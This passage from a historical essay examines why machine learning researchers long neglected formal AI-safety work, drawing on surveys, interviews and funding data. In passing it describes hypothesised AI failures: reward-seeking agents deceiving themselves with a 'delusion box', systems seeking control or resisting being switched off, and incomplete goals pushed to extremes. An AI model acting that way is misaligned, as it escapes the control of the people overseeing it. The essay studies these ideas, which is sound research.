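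In *Facing AI extinction*, Krueger (2023) argues that the main reasons for dismissing the risk of extinction were "cultural and historical". He writes that after several rounds of hype, most researchers had narrowed their ambitions to tasks such as autonomous driving and no longer asked what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence. When outsiders did ask, researchers quickly attributed the question to ignorance.

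Sociologists call the public side of this "boundary-work," which Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, defines as scientists attributing selected qualities to science to distinguish it from something else. Scientists do this to gain authority and money, to deny them to rivals, and to protect their independence. The qualities they select depend on the rival. The Victorian physicist John Tyndall described science as empirical and useful when competing with the clergy, but as theoretical and worth pursuing for its own sake when competing with engineers.

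Gieryn's second case is phrenology, the theory that the shape of the skull reveals a person's character. In Edinburgh in the early 1800s, its leading advocate, George Combe, held that the cerebellum controlled sexual activity and was larger in men. The philosopher William Hamilton took measurements and found the opposite. Combe answered that phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one. He also rejected the verdict of experts, saying most had already expressed contempt for phrenology. Local anatomists kept him out of the university and the learned societies, but some of the ideas he promoted later became part of physiological psychology.

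Machine learning researchers seem to have treated MIRI similarly, taking up the shutdown problem while keeping some distance from the people who had named it. The comparison only partly fits, because Orseau and Leike joined a leading laboratory and brought their ideas with them. The anatomists also shouldn't be faulted for drawing a boundary, since they were right about the skulls.

Saving time is a simpler reason than rivalry to judge a paper by its association with futurists. Suppose one in fifty papers from futurists is worth the three hours it takes to read, compared with one in five from a major conference. A researcher would spend 150 hours on the futurists' papers for each good one, and only 15 on the conference's. It would then be sensible to ignore the futurists, even though that means missing some good work. A researcher might do so even if no colleague or journalist would ever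 know what they had read.

### What researchers objected to

Peter Gacs, who answered Kruel's emailed questions about AI risk, began by saying that the questions, and LessWrong, seemed to him to be influenced by Kurzweil's books. He had not read them, and said that waiting until he had would delay his answers indefinitely. His response matters because he specialises in algorithmic information theory, the mathematics behind AIXI, and so was among the people best equipped to read the formal papers. The association didn't put him off altogether, since he answered the questions at some length. Another respondent, Michael Dyer, referred Kruel to *The Singularity Is Near* when asked for a date for human-level AI, though the question had not mentioned Kurzweil, and added at least 50 years to Kurzweil's forecast.

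Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who had recently become head of AI research at Facebook, was blunter. Piatetsky (2014), in *Part 2 of the Interview with Yann LeCun*, asked him whether we would reach Kurzweil's singularity. LeCun thought intelligent machines were clearly a matter of time, but pointed out that futurists have an incentive to make bold predictions. A year later he told the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* that, as far as he could see, Kurzweil had added nothing to the science of AI. Rough Type's *Brains, real and metaphorical* excerpts the interview, in which LeCun also blamed the AI winters on people who had claimed things they couldn't deliver. (One reader thought he was too harsh, because Kurzweil had built a machine that read printed text aloud to blind people in the 1970s.)

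LeCun also had a technical objection: the first part of an S-shaped curve looks just like an exponential. If one quantity starts at 1 and doubles at each step, and another starts the same way but can never exceed 1,000, they stand at 32 and about 31 after five steps. After fifteen, the first has passed 32,000 while the second is still below 1,000. Someone who saw only the first five steps could not tell which curve they were on. This is a good argument against Kurzweil's forecasts, but it does not apply to the delusion box.

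The interviewer, Lee Gomes, had noticed that AI researchers were extremely dismissive of the singularity in private but much more temperate in public, and asked whether this was because so many powerful people in Silicon Valley believed in it. His observation suggests that the private scorn was sincere, since hostility meant mainly to protect the field's reputation should have been stronger in public. But LeCun's answer fits the idea that the field was guarding its reputation. He said researchers have to be optimistic without overselling, and that hype "makes the life of serious and honest scientists considerably more difficult".

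Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher, complained in *The AI Misinformation Epidemic* that educated people who heard what he did would quickly ask about the singularity, which he called "a quasi-religious event". Like LeCun, he was objecting to Kurzweil. The best evidence that this kind of reputation affected safety research is Open Philanthropy's 2016 account of its grant. Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI had often presented the problem of giving AI the right values in ways that made mainstream researchers more dismissive of it, or unwilling to work on such risks "for fear of being associated with MIRI and its ideas". It also mentioned unprofessional behaviour by MIRI's staff. It gave no examples or names, so outsiders can't check these claims, but its advisers worked in machine learning and were in a position to know. It also credited MIRI with writing about the problem in depth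 as early as 2001, when very few others did.

### New name, new speakers

If the name had been the obstacle, relations with AI researchers should have improved after it changed in January 2013. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, they did improve under Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute from 2011 to 2015. But MIRI had no paper at NIPS or ICML in the three years after the change, and Open Philanthropy was still describing a fear of association after that. The effect of the name is also hard to isolate, because MIRI moved to full-time technical research in the same year. That research could have caused any improvement, or researchers could have disliked it, which would explain a lack of improvement.

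DeepMind's ties to the movement were as close as those of the formal safety researchers. Two of its founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, spoke at the 2010 Singularity Summit, and Peter Thiel, who had funded the Singularity Institute, became an early investor. Legg had also written his thesis on AIXI. Machine learning researchers still admired the company once it had a program that played Atari games. Good results seem to have outweighed the association, and the safety papers had no comparable results.

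In 2014, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* took the argument from what Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* calls "the depths of the rationalist blogosphere" to the bestseller list, and it was part of the motivation for founding OpenAI. As an Oxford professor, Bostrom was a more respectable advocate for the argument, but he was not a complete outsider to the movement, having co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. Krueger recalls that researchers still often dismissed the book as "philosophy", as though that were enough to refute it.

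Stuart Russell is the cleaner test because he had co-written the field's standard textbook and had no part in the movement. In 2013, before Bostrom's book came out, he raised the subject on a panel at IJCAI, a leading AI conference, and in April 2014 he published a warning with Stephen Hawking and the physicist Max Tegmark. Later that year the computer scientist Jaron Lanier responded to similar warnings by Hawking and Elon Musk, and Russell was among those who replied to Lanier in *The Myth Of AI*. Russell wrote that a system optimising a goal that mentions only some of the things people care about will often push the others to extreme values, and that this worry had nothing to do with machines becoming conscious. His argument was close to the subject of the formal papers, in language that any machine learning researcher could follow.

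Krueger remembers that people around him wrote Russell off as a "GOFAI" ("good old-fashioned AI") researcher, meaning one who relied on hand-written rules and logic instead of learning from data. Russell had published on machine learning for years, including the paper that introduced inverse reinforcement learning. Kurzweil's critics had objected that he was not a scientist and Bostrom's that he was a philosopher, while Russell was dismissed as the wrong kind of scientist. Tyndall also changed his grounds while keeping his verdict, so this looks like boundary-work. But it also suggests that the speaker's associations were not the main problem, because Russell had no disreputable ones. These researchers were rejecting the view all three men expressed, that AI might become far more capable than people and that this was worth discussing now.

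Russell's public warnings had persuaded few people in Krueger's circle, but his standing helped his group's mathematical work gain acceptance. In 2016 NIPS published the group's formal paper on a robot unsure of its owner's goals.

Bengio, too, objected partly to the company kept by people who worried about AI, complaining of too much science fiction. But in an interview excerpted in V_V's LessWrong post *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*, he gave a different reason, that some people were "grossly overestimating the progress that has been made". Someone could hold that view of the technology without disliking futurists.

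### Safety without extinction, and the 2023 statement

In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, Krueger argues that people adopted the name "AI safety" in about 2015 to make work on extinction risk legitimate by grouping it with ordinary problems, such as preventing crashes by self-driving cars. His example is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Its main problems overlapped with those in the formal papers, and Christiano, one of its co-authors, had worked with MIRI, but its argument did not depend on superintelligence. Machine learning researchers accepted it, which suggests that they could tolerate both the problems and some of the people working on them. It also proposed experiments and had authors at Google, so the absence of superintelligence does not fully explain its acceptance.

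The stigma has since moved from one label to another. A researcher recently told Krueger that he did "alignment, not that crazy safety stuff", and Krueger thinks the researcher might have said the opposite five years earlier. The stigma seems to be attached to the idea of extinction, since a new label should have removed it if the problem had been one institute's name or one group's manners.

By 2016 Krueger's colleagues no longer mocked him. When he told strangers at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, they said that was cool and described their own research. He felt they were politely changing the subject, as one might with a cult member. Most of these people were still not interested even though much of the open hostility had gone, so hostility was at most part of the reason for the neglect.

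Krueger has told Canadian MPs that extinction was "a taboo topic" for most of his time in the field. A taboo can survive even if many people privately disagree with it, because each of them expects the others to disapprove. In March 2023 the White House press secretary laughed at a reporter's question about whether AI might kill everyone. That May the Center for AI Safety published a statement on extinction risk that Krueger had proposed earlier in the year. It was a good way to break the taboo because it was a single sentence, which people could sign without agreeing about causes or remedies. The organisers explained that such concerns could be difficult to voice and that they wanted experts to see how many others shared them. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but LeCun did not.

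The signers had not joined the singularity movement, but critics soon put them in the same category. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) counts Hinton and Bengio among "the AI safety people" and remarks that their warnings sound like science fiction, although they mean every word. Anyone who had thought the subject disreputable because of who talked about it now had to explain why two of the three leading figures in deep learning were talking about it. But the statement did little to increase interest in the formal papers. Bengio later worked with Hutter on a paper using Solomonoff's theory, but most signers showed no sign of returning to AIXI or MIRI's theorems. That is hard to explain if reputation had mainly kept readers away from the mathematics.

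### Whether the distrust was deserved

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who co-led Google's AI ethics team, and the philosopher Émile Torres think there are good reasons to distrust the group. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024) they argue that seven overlapping movements lie behind the effort to build AGI. The initials stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres trace the bundle to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. The biologist Julian Huxley, for example, popularised the word "transhumanism" and was president of the British Eugenics Society. They think the old discriminatory attitudes persist among people who want to build AGI, and that talk of safety and of benefiting humanity helps companies escape accountability for harm to marginalised groups.

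They also argue, on engineering grounds, that researchers should build systems for specific tasks instead of AGI. Engineers can test a system that has a defined purpose, such as transcribing speech, but AGI has no defined purpose, so by this argument nobody can test whether it is safe.

In 2023, Eli Sennesh and James Hughes, a sociologist and former director of the World Transhumanist Association, responded to an earlier version of the argument. They compared it to a conspiracy theory because it treats movements with different members and politics as a single force. They also pointed out that it ignores a long left-wing tradition of hoping that technology would transform humanity.

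Yudkowsky called himself a singularitarian and Bostrom was a leading transhumanist, so the personal links between the movements are real. It is much harder to show that eugenics shaped their writing about AI, and knowing where an idea came from does not establish whether a reward-seeking agent would use a delusion box. The engineering argument is a more serious problem for the formal papers, because Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, which might have supplied the missing definition, depends on an arbitrary choice of universal computer.

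Neither argument does much to explain why researchers ignored the papers a decade earlier. Gacs, LeCun and Lipton complained about prophecy and bad science and did not mention eugenics.

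## The belief that human-level AI was far off

Gacs, who had noticed Kurzweil's influence in Kruel's questions, also gave Kruel a forecast. He was cautious with numbers because the promise of AI was already 50 years old, but he thought people would keep joking about stupid machines for at least another 80 years. Someone who believes that has a reason to ignore AI safety even without disliking the people who promote it. The belief could have led a researcher to ignore newspaper articles about AI risk as well as formal work such as the delusion box.

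### The argument that safety could wait

The usual argument was that safety work could wait because human-level AI was decades away and nobody knew what kind of machine it would be, so work done early probably wouldn't fit it.

Andrew Ng, who had started Google's deep learning project and was then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, gave the best-known version of this argument in March 2015. He said he didn't work on keeping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He thought people might settle Mars one day and overcrowd it, but he saw nothing useful to do about it yet.

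The Future of Life Institute's *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* answers the forecast that human-level AI was far off with examples of experts who wrongly dismissed new technology. Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his time, called atomic power "moonshine" in 1933, and Britain's Astronomer Royal called interplanetary travel "utter bilge" in 1956, the year before Sputnik. Two anecdotes don't show much, since nobody collects the occasions when a sceptical expert was right. But some early safety work is justified if the chance of building human-level AI is more than negligible, just as people insure their houses without expecting them to burn down.

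The claim that early safety work won't fit the AGI that is eventually built is harder to answer, because nobody in 2012 could have described the language models of 2022. However, it counts more heavily against experiments than against formal work. Experiments on the neural networks of 2012 might have been useless if AGI turned out to be something else, whereas Ring and Orseau's argument applies to any sufficiently capable reward-seeker, whatever its design. Researchers who expected AGI to look nothing like the systems of the time should therefore have preferred the formal papers, and those who expected neural networks to lead to AGI could have started experimenting on them.

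Stuart Russell replied that even a distant danger may require work now, because when to start depends on how long the solution takes as well as on when the danger arrives. He pointed out that if astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 50 years, nobody would say it was too soon to think about it. In answer to Ng, he compared AI researchers to people who are already planning the move to Mars without having considered what they will breathe there.

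### What researchers predicted before 2016

AAAI, the main professional society for AI, looked into the matter before most of the formal papers existed. Its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, convened a panel in 2008, and AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Ng. They modelled their meeting on the 1975 conference at Asilomar in California where biologists agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering. Horvitz and Selman reported in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009) that the group was sceptical about an intelligence explosion and about people losing control of AI on a large scale. The group suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were. In a later set of slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that members wanted careful study but saw "no high urgency for immediate action". He added that the warnings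 had come from outside AI and struck the members as alarmist.

Kruel had no sampling method. He asked his respondents by what years they thought there was a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level AI. Some also said how concerned they were about the danger.

| Respondent | 10% | 50% | 90% | View of the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monica Anderson, AGI researcher | 2020 | 2026 | 2034 | Recommended an article called "Problem Solved: Unfriendly AI" |
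| Eray Özkural, AGI researcher | 2025 | 2030 | 2045 | Didn't think friendly AI was "such a big concern" |
| Laurent Orseau | 2017 | 2032 | 2100 | "Quite important" |
| Nils Nilsson | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 | Wanted work to begin at once |
| Kevin Korb | 2050 | 2200 | 2500 | "The key issue in the ethics of AI" |

The people at the top of this table expected human-level AI soonest but were the least worried, the opposite of what we would see if distance explained indifference. Five people are a small sample, though, and two of them were trying to build AGI themselves, which tends to go with optimism. They also weren't all forecasting the same thing, since Nilsson replaced Kruel's wording with his own test, whether machines could do about 80% of human jobs. Still, a distant forecast did not rule out concern, as Korb put human-level AI almost two centuries away and already considered its safety a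 serious question.

Some researchers said they weren't worried because human-level AI was far off. David Plaisted wrote that he had long wondered about such questions and was surprised that people weren't more concerned, but that he wasn't worried because the problems of AI looked so difficult at the moment. He also said that human-level AI always takes longer to arrive than people expect. Peter Bentley, of University College London, wished the field were on track to build something as clever as a frog.

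The field's history gave researchers some grounds for believing that human-level AI was far off. According to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), most respondents to a poll that Donald Michie published in 1973 already thought it was at least 50 years away. To a researcher who had lived through two AI winters, a forecast of several decades meant that human-level AI would not arrive within any period they could plan for.

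The first well-known survey, Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), gave a much nearer date. In 2012 and 2013 it asked four groups of experts when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and the median respondent gave a 50% chance by 2040. But the sample leaned towards enthusiasts. AI professor Toby Walsh pointed out in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) that 72 of the 170 respondents came from an AGI conference and only 29 were among the hundred most cited authors in AI. The AGI groups gave the shortest forecasts, though the median for the 29 was 2050, only ten years later than the overall median.

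### The machine learning authors of 2015

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of mainstream machine learning researchers. In May and June 2016, Grace and colleagues wrote to 1,634 people who had published at the previous year's NIPS or ICML, the two conferences where formal safety papers had hardly ever appeared, and 352 replied. The invitation did not mention the subject, so people with strong opinions about AI risk had no special reason to answer. Grace and colleagues asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 10% chance within nine years and a 50% chance within 45 years, or by 2061.

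If making human-level AI safe took nine years of work, then by these estimates researchers who started in 2016 would have a 10% chance of finishing too late. If they waited 36 years to start, the chance would be 50%. This somewhat overstates the risk of waiting, because people who wait can watch for signs that AI is getting close, and may need less time if they have better tools by then. Karnofsky had defended waiting on roughly these grounds in his 2013 conversation with Yudkowsky, but waiting works only if the signs come early enough.

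The 2061 forecast depended on how the question was asked and who answered it. When Grace and colleagues asked some respondents about jobs instead of tasks, the forecast for machines that could do every job moved to 2138, although a machine that is better than people at every task should be able to do every job. Respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected machines to beat people at every task in 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. A belief that can shift by three quarters of a century when the question changes probably didn't guide many people's choice of what to work on.

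The survey also included an excerpt from Russell's 2014 reply to Jaron Lanier, on the danger of giving a system an incomplete goal. Grace and colleagues asked two questions about it that are directly relevant to the argument for waiting.

| Is it an important problem? | | Is it valuable to work on it now, compared with other problems in the field? | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not a real problem | 11% | Much less valuable | 22% |
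| Not important | 19% | Less valuable | 41% |
| Moderately important | 31% | As valuable | 28% |
| Important | 34% | More valuable | 7% |
| Among the most important in the field | 5% | Much more valuable | 1.4% |

Of the respondents, 70% thought the problem at least moderately important, and 63% thought it less valuable to work on now than other problems. If the same people answered both questions, at least 33% held both views, as someone who accepted the argument for waiting would. This is the best evidence that many machine learning researchers accepted that argument. It isn't conclusive, because Grace and colleagues did not ask for reasons, and a respondent might have thought the problem important and near but seen no way to make progress.

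If the respondents were typical of the 1,634 authors, the small numbers at the bottom of the table represent about 140 people who had just published at NIPS or ICML and thought this problem more valuable to work on than other problems in their field. That is several times as many people as were writing formal safety papers. The belief that human-level AI was far off can't explain why those 140 didn't turn to the existing literature.

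### A reason or a justification

A researcher who was 30 in 2016 would be 75 in 2061. The median respondent had worked in the field for only six years, so by their own forecast many respondents had an even chance of living to see machines outdo people at everything. Researchers also often work on distant goals. Hinton worked on neural networks for about three decades before AlexNet, which he could do because he could publish results along the way. The formal safety papers made that very difficult for a machine learning researcher.

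Hinton's remarks are a reason to doubt that researchers ignored safety only because they thought human-level AI was far off. At a Royal Society meeting in London in 2015, he told a writer for *The New Yorker* that he did not expect human-level AI before 2070, but that he expected governments to use it to terrorise people. Asked why he continued his research, he said that the prospect of discovery was too sweet. Expecting it to take decades seems to have made it easier for him to continue work that he already thought might end badly.

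Bengio's early comments are closer to the argument for waiting. His complaint that people were grossly overestimating the progress of AI was a claim about the technology, and he said much the same to his students as to reporters.

Oren Etzioni, who had sat on the AAAI panel and ran an AI institute in Seattle, used distance as a reason not to worry about superintelligence. In 2016 he asked 193 AAAI fellows when it would arrive, and 80 answered. Two thirds chose "more than 25 years" and a quarter chose "never". Etzioni counted both answers as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and *MIT Technology Review* reported in the headline of his article that the experts did not see a threat to humanity. The survey had not asked about threats, and "more than 25 years" was the right choice both for someone who agreed with the 2061 forecast and for someone very worried about superintelligence arriving in 2045.

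### Later surveys

If researchers ignored safety mainly because they thought human-level AI was far off, their concern should have risen when their forecasts shortened and stayed flat otherwise. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) repeated the 2016 questions in October 2023 with 2,778 respondents from six major venues, and compared the results with those of a 2022 survey. Another group had asked a similar question in late 2019 for *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022).

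| Year | Who answered | What machines would be able to do | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | Four groups, many from an AGI conference | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| 2016 | NIPS and ICML authors | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2061 |
| 2019 | Machine learning researchers | Every task or almost every task | 2060 |
| 2022 | NeurIPS and ICML authors | As in 2016 | 2060 |
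| 2023 | Authors at six venues | As in 2016 | 2047 |

The forecast for human-level AI hardly moved between 2016 and 2022. People who answered in both 2016 and 2019 moved their estimates later, from 2062 to 2076, although the change was not statistically significant. In the fourteen months around the release of ChatGPT, the forecast moved 13 years earlier. The larger sample doesn't explain this shift, since NeurIPS and ICML authors gave about the same answers as the other respondents in 2023.

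Concern about AI safety and forecasts of human-level AI changed at different times. The share of survey respondents who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 48% in 2016 to 70% in 2023, but nearly all of that rise had happened by 2022, while the forecast stayed the same. When the forecast moved much closer in 2023, the share barely changed. The median chance that respondents gave to an outcome as bad as human extinction stayed at 5%, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%, though answers to questions that asked directly about extinction were steadier. Different people answered each time, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the belief that human-level AI was far off was not the main cause of low concern.

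Some of the 2023 results point the other way. Respondents who had studied in Asia expected machines to outperform people 11 years sooner than other respondents did, and their median estimate of the chance of extinction was 10%, compared with 5% for those from Europe and North America. But on a more general question about how good or bad the long run would be, the Asian respondents gave very bad outcomes the same 5% chance as the North Americans did, and very good outcomes a higher chance. Their shorter timelines seem to have led them to expect larger effects, both good and bad.

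By 2023, 54% of respondents placed Russell's problem in the top two categories of importance, up from 39% in 2016, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. They still did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems, even though the forecast date for human-level AI was 14 years earlier than in 2016. The belief that human-level AI was far off therefore could not fully explain why they considered the problem important but did not favor working on it.

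The wording of the question mattered as much as ever. Respondents asked for the year when the chance of human-level AI would reach 50% put it 17 years away, while the answers of those asked for the probability for particular years implied 34 years. The combined forecast for machines that could do every job was 2116.

Newer surveys have mostly questioned other kinds of people. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* surveyed mostly forecasters and junior AI professionals. Half expected machines that outdo people at everything by 2030, and 90% expected them by 2040. Three quarters also gave more than a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, so early dates and worry go together in this group. This is weak evidence about which came first, because people who worry about AI are more likely to take up forecasting it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario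 Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 panel on which a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30%.

### The forecasts and the present

Researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues in 2023 expected AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium problem, in about 27 years, around 2050. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis came in November 2026. A month later, djbinder's LessWrong post *Quantifying the mathocalypse* counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. Researchers surveyed in 2016 had expected to wait 43 years for programs that routinely proved publishable theorems. Some of their other forecasts were too early. They expected robots to fold laundry as well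 as a shop assistant by about 2022, and the researchers surveyed in 2023 still placed this in the future.

METR, a testing organisation, measures AI progress without relying on opinion. It finds how long tasks, mostly in software, take a skilled person, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reports that this length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The best public model could handle tasks of about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

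Software tasks with checkable answers are far from all the tasks that people do. But if the length of task that AI systems can complete doubles every 3.6 months, they would go from doing an hour's work to doing a 40-hour week's work in about 19 months. That is too short for nine years of safety research, which is a problem for the plan of waiting for signs.

### Hinton and Bengio in 2023

In May 2023, Hinton told the *New York Times* that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or even longer, but no longer did. That month he estimated 5 to 20 years, without much confidence. He changed his mind because of how language models compared with brains. The largest models then had perhaps a trillion connections, against about 100 trillion in a human brain, yet contained far more knowledge than any one person has, so he thought their way of learning might be better than the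 brain's. Thousands of copies of a network can also be trained on different data and combine their weight changes, whereas people have to explain what they have learned in words.

Bengio changed his mind in the same months. He told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that human-level AI, which he and others had thought was decades or even centuries off, might be only a few years or decades away. He has since said that he had come across the arguments about AI risk years before and looked the other way, in part because researchers want to feel good about their work. By that account, his long forecast was sincere, but it also let him avoid thinking hard about arguments that his own students were raising with him.

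Both men became more concerned when their forecasts shortened, as we would expect if researchers had ignored safety because they thought human-level AI was far off. But a shorter forecast isn't enough to produce concern. Yann LeCun wrote in 2024 that human-level AI might take several years, if not a decade, and he still puts the risk of catastrophe close to zero.

### Whether shorter forecasts brought readers to the papers

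Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people, mostly academics who had published at NeurIPS, about a tenth of those contacted. Even then, 42% agreed that AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about", while 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. At least a fifth or so must have agreed with both statements, if the same people answered. (Field defined AGI demandingly, as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.)

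Field also asked respondents how well they knew particular concepts. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence, the usual name for Omohundro's idea about self-protecting systems, or knew only the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. Only 8% knew much about coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed. These terms are specialised, and about 40% had never heard of Markov random fields, a standard topic in machine learning textbooks, or knew only the name. But instrumental convergence can be explained in one sentence, and most arguments about AI and off switches start from it.

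The respondents who knew least about these ideas were also the least concerned. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems that outperform their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. The association is weak, though. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that the risks are overstated was 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Safety researchers, who made up about one in eleven respondents, may account for a good part of the association because they both know the vocabulary and worry about the risks.

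Field tried to test the effect of knowledge directly by giving people one of four short texts at random. Three were Russell's essay, a warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and a dramatic account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth was a magazine article that did not mention AGI. Readers found Russell's essay the most convincing, but they hardly changed their minds. Only 87 people reached this part of the study, about 22 per text, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. Still, it does not support the idea that researchers would have worried if they had been shown the argument.

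Few of those who started to worry about AI after 2022 went back to the earlier mathematical work. Hinton often makes Omohundro's argument that a capable system will seek more control because control helps with almost any goal, but he makes it without AIXI or a theorem. Bengio's work with Hutter is the main exception.

Expecting human-level AI sooner makes formal safety papers less attractive, because basic theory takes time to become a method. Open Philanthropy's advisers thought this of MIRI's research in 2016. The papers should have appealed most to people who thought that AGI was 50 years away and would probably not be a neural network, because they had time to develop the theory and would have learned little from experiments on existing systems. Many researchers at NIPS and ICML in 2016 held these views, but they did not read the papers either.

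## Money, careers and commercial use

Before 2015, there were almost no grants, jobs or products in AI safety. A machine learning researcher who took the danger seriously and expected to have decades to study it still needed funding, and spending a month on the formal papers was unlikely to lead to a salary, a student or a promotion.

### A field that cost $1.75 million a year

AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimates that in 2014 two institutes, MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, did almost all the work on AI safety and spent $1.75 million on it between them. Their total budgets were a little larger. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) gives MIRI's 2014 revenue as $1,237,557 and the Future of Humanity Institute's 2013 budget as about $1 million, though the latter also studied other dangers. AI Impacts roughly estimates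 that one company researcher cost $300,000 a year, including computing. At that price, the $1.75 million would have paid for fewer than six researchers.

Spending on AI safety rose to about $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016, partly because companies began to hire. AI Impacts estimated that at the end of 2016 DeepMind had three or four full-time safety researchers, most of whom had just arrived. OpenAI and Google Brain, Google's other deep learning group, each had the equivalent of about one. MIRI had seven research fellows. That makes at most 14 technical jobs outside the universities, in a field whose two main conferences had more than 1,600 authors in 2015. Several of the company researchers had moved from existing safety institutes.

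A shortage of money explains why few people changed fields better than it explains why few people read the papers, since a researcher could read about the delusion box in an evening without a grant. But researchers mostly cite work they build on, and building on it takes months, so the shortage would have kept citations low even if many people had been curious.

A lack of money can't explain why formal research did worse than other kinds of safety research, because it was the best-funded technical safety work in the years when machine learning researchers ignored it. MIRI received about half of the field's money in 2014 and was still the largest technical group at the end of 2016.

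### Three hundred applications

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico and published the open letter that Krueger and Bengio argued about in Montreal. After respected researchers had signed it, Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million. Revathi Kumar (2015) quotes his reason in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important".

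The Future of Life Institute asked for proposals at short notice. By the end of March it had received about 300 applications requesting about $100 million in total, according to its *AI grant results* (2015). It invited about the best quarter to submit full proposals, and on 1 July it announced 37 winners, who shared about $7 million. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 because it thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. It described the awards as the first set of grants aimed explicitly at mainstream academic work on AI safety.

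In the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research*, Cecilia Tilli of the Future of Humanity Institute took the 300 applications as a sign of "rapidly growing interest". Her institute had just won a share of the largest grant, and there are reasons to discount the number. Only the 75 or so teams in the second round had to write a full proposal. Academics also apply for whatever funding they can find, and the call covered law, economics and autonomous weapons as well as computer science.

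A year and a half later, Open Philanthropy had grown more worried that some researchers had relabelled their existing work as safety research. Daniel Dewey thought four of the 37 projects were especially likely to help the field grow. He judged another nine promising enough for Open Philanthropy to fund and unlikely to have happened without the programme. Eight other grants had gone to people in the effective altruism movement, a community that tries to do as much good as possible with its money and time, who would probably have done something similar anyway. Dewey said he had not looked at the projects in depth. On his figures, the money produced new and worthwhile work in about a third of cases, which suggests some interest in safety research, but much less than one would expect from 300 applications.

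The grants were also too small to attract the researchers who were hardest to recruit. Many ran for three years at about $60,000 a year, less than the cost of one graduate student. The institute told finalists that proposals under $100,000 had a better chance, and some strong applicants from leading universities withdrew. Open Philanthropy thought the low budgets might have contributed to both the withdrawals and the under-representation of deep learning. Only one of the 37 project titles mentions a deep network. The round therefore provides little evidence about deep learning researchers, who had other offers.

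The amounts in the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) add up to $6.7 million. Sorted roughly by subject, they went to the following kinds of work:

| Kind of work | Grants | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Formal AI safety research | 2 | $286,750 |
| Proofs and guarantees for more ordinary AI systems | 3 | $550,813 |
| Learning or predicting what people want | 4 | $639,939 |
| An Oxford–Cambridge centre for AI policy | 1 | $1,500,000 |
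| Everything else, from anomaly detection to weapons policy | 27 | $3,727,328 |

Formal safety research received about 4% of the money the Future of Life Institute granted in 2015. The share rises to about 9% if Stuart Russell's grant is counted, since his group would soon publish its game about paperclips and staples. One of the two formal grants gave MIRI $250,000 for work that included better toy models of a corrigible agent. In its proposal, reprinted in the institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, MIRI compared itself to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who worked out the equation for an ideal rocket in 1903, long before anyone could launch a rocket into space. The other gave Ramana Kumar $36,750 to build agents that reason about their own modifications. Kumar had already written a paper with MIRI's Benya Fallenstein, so neither grant went to a newcomer to formal safety research.

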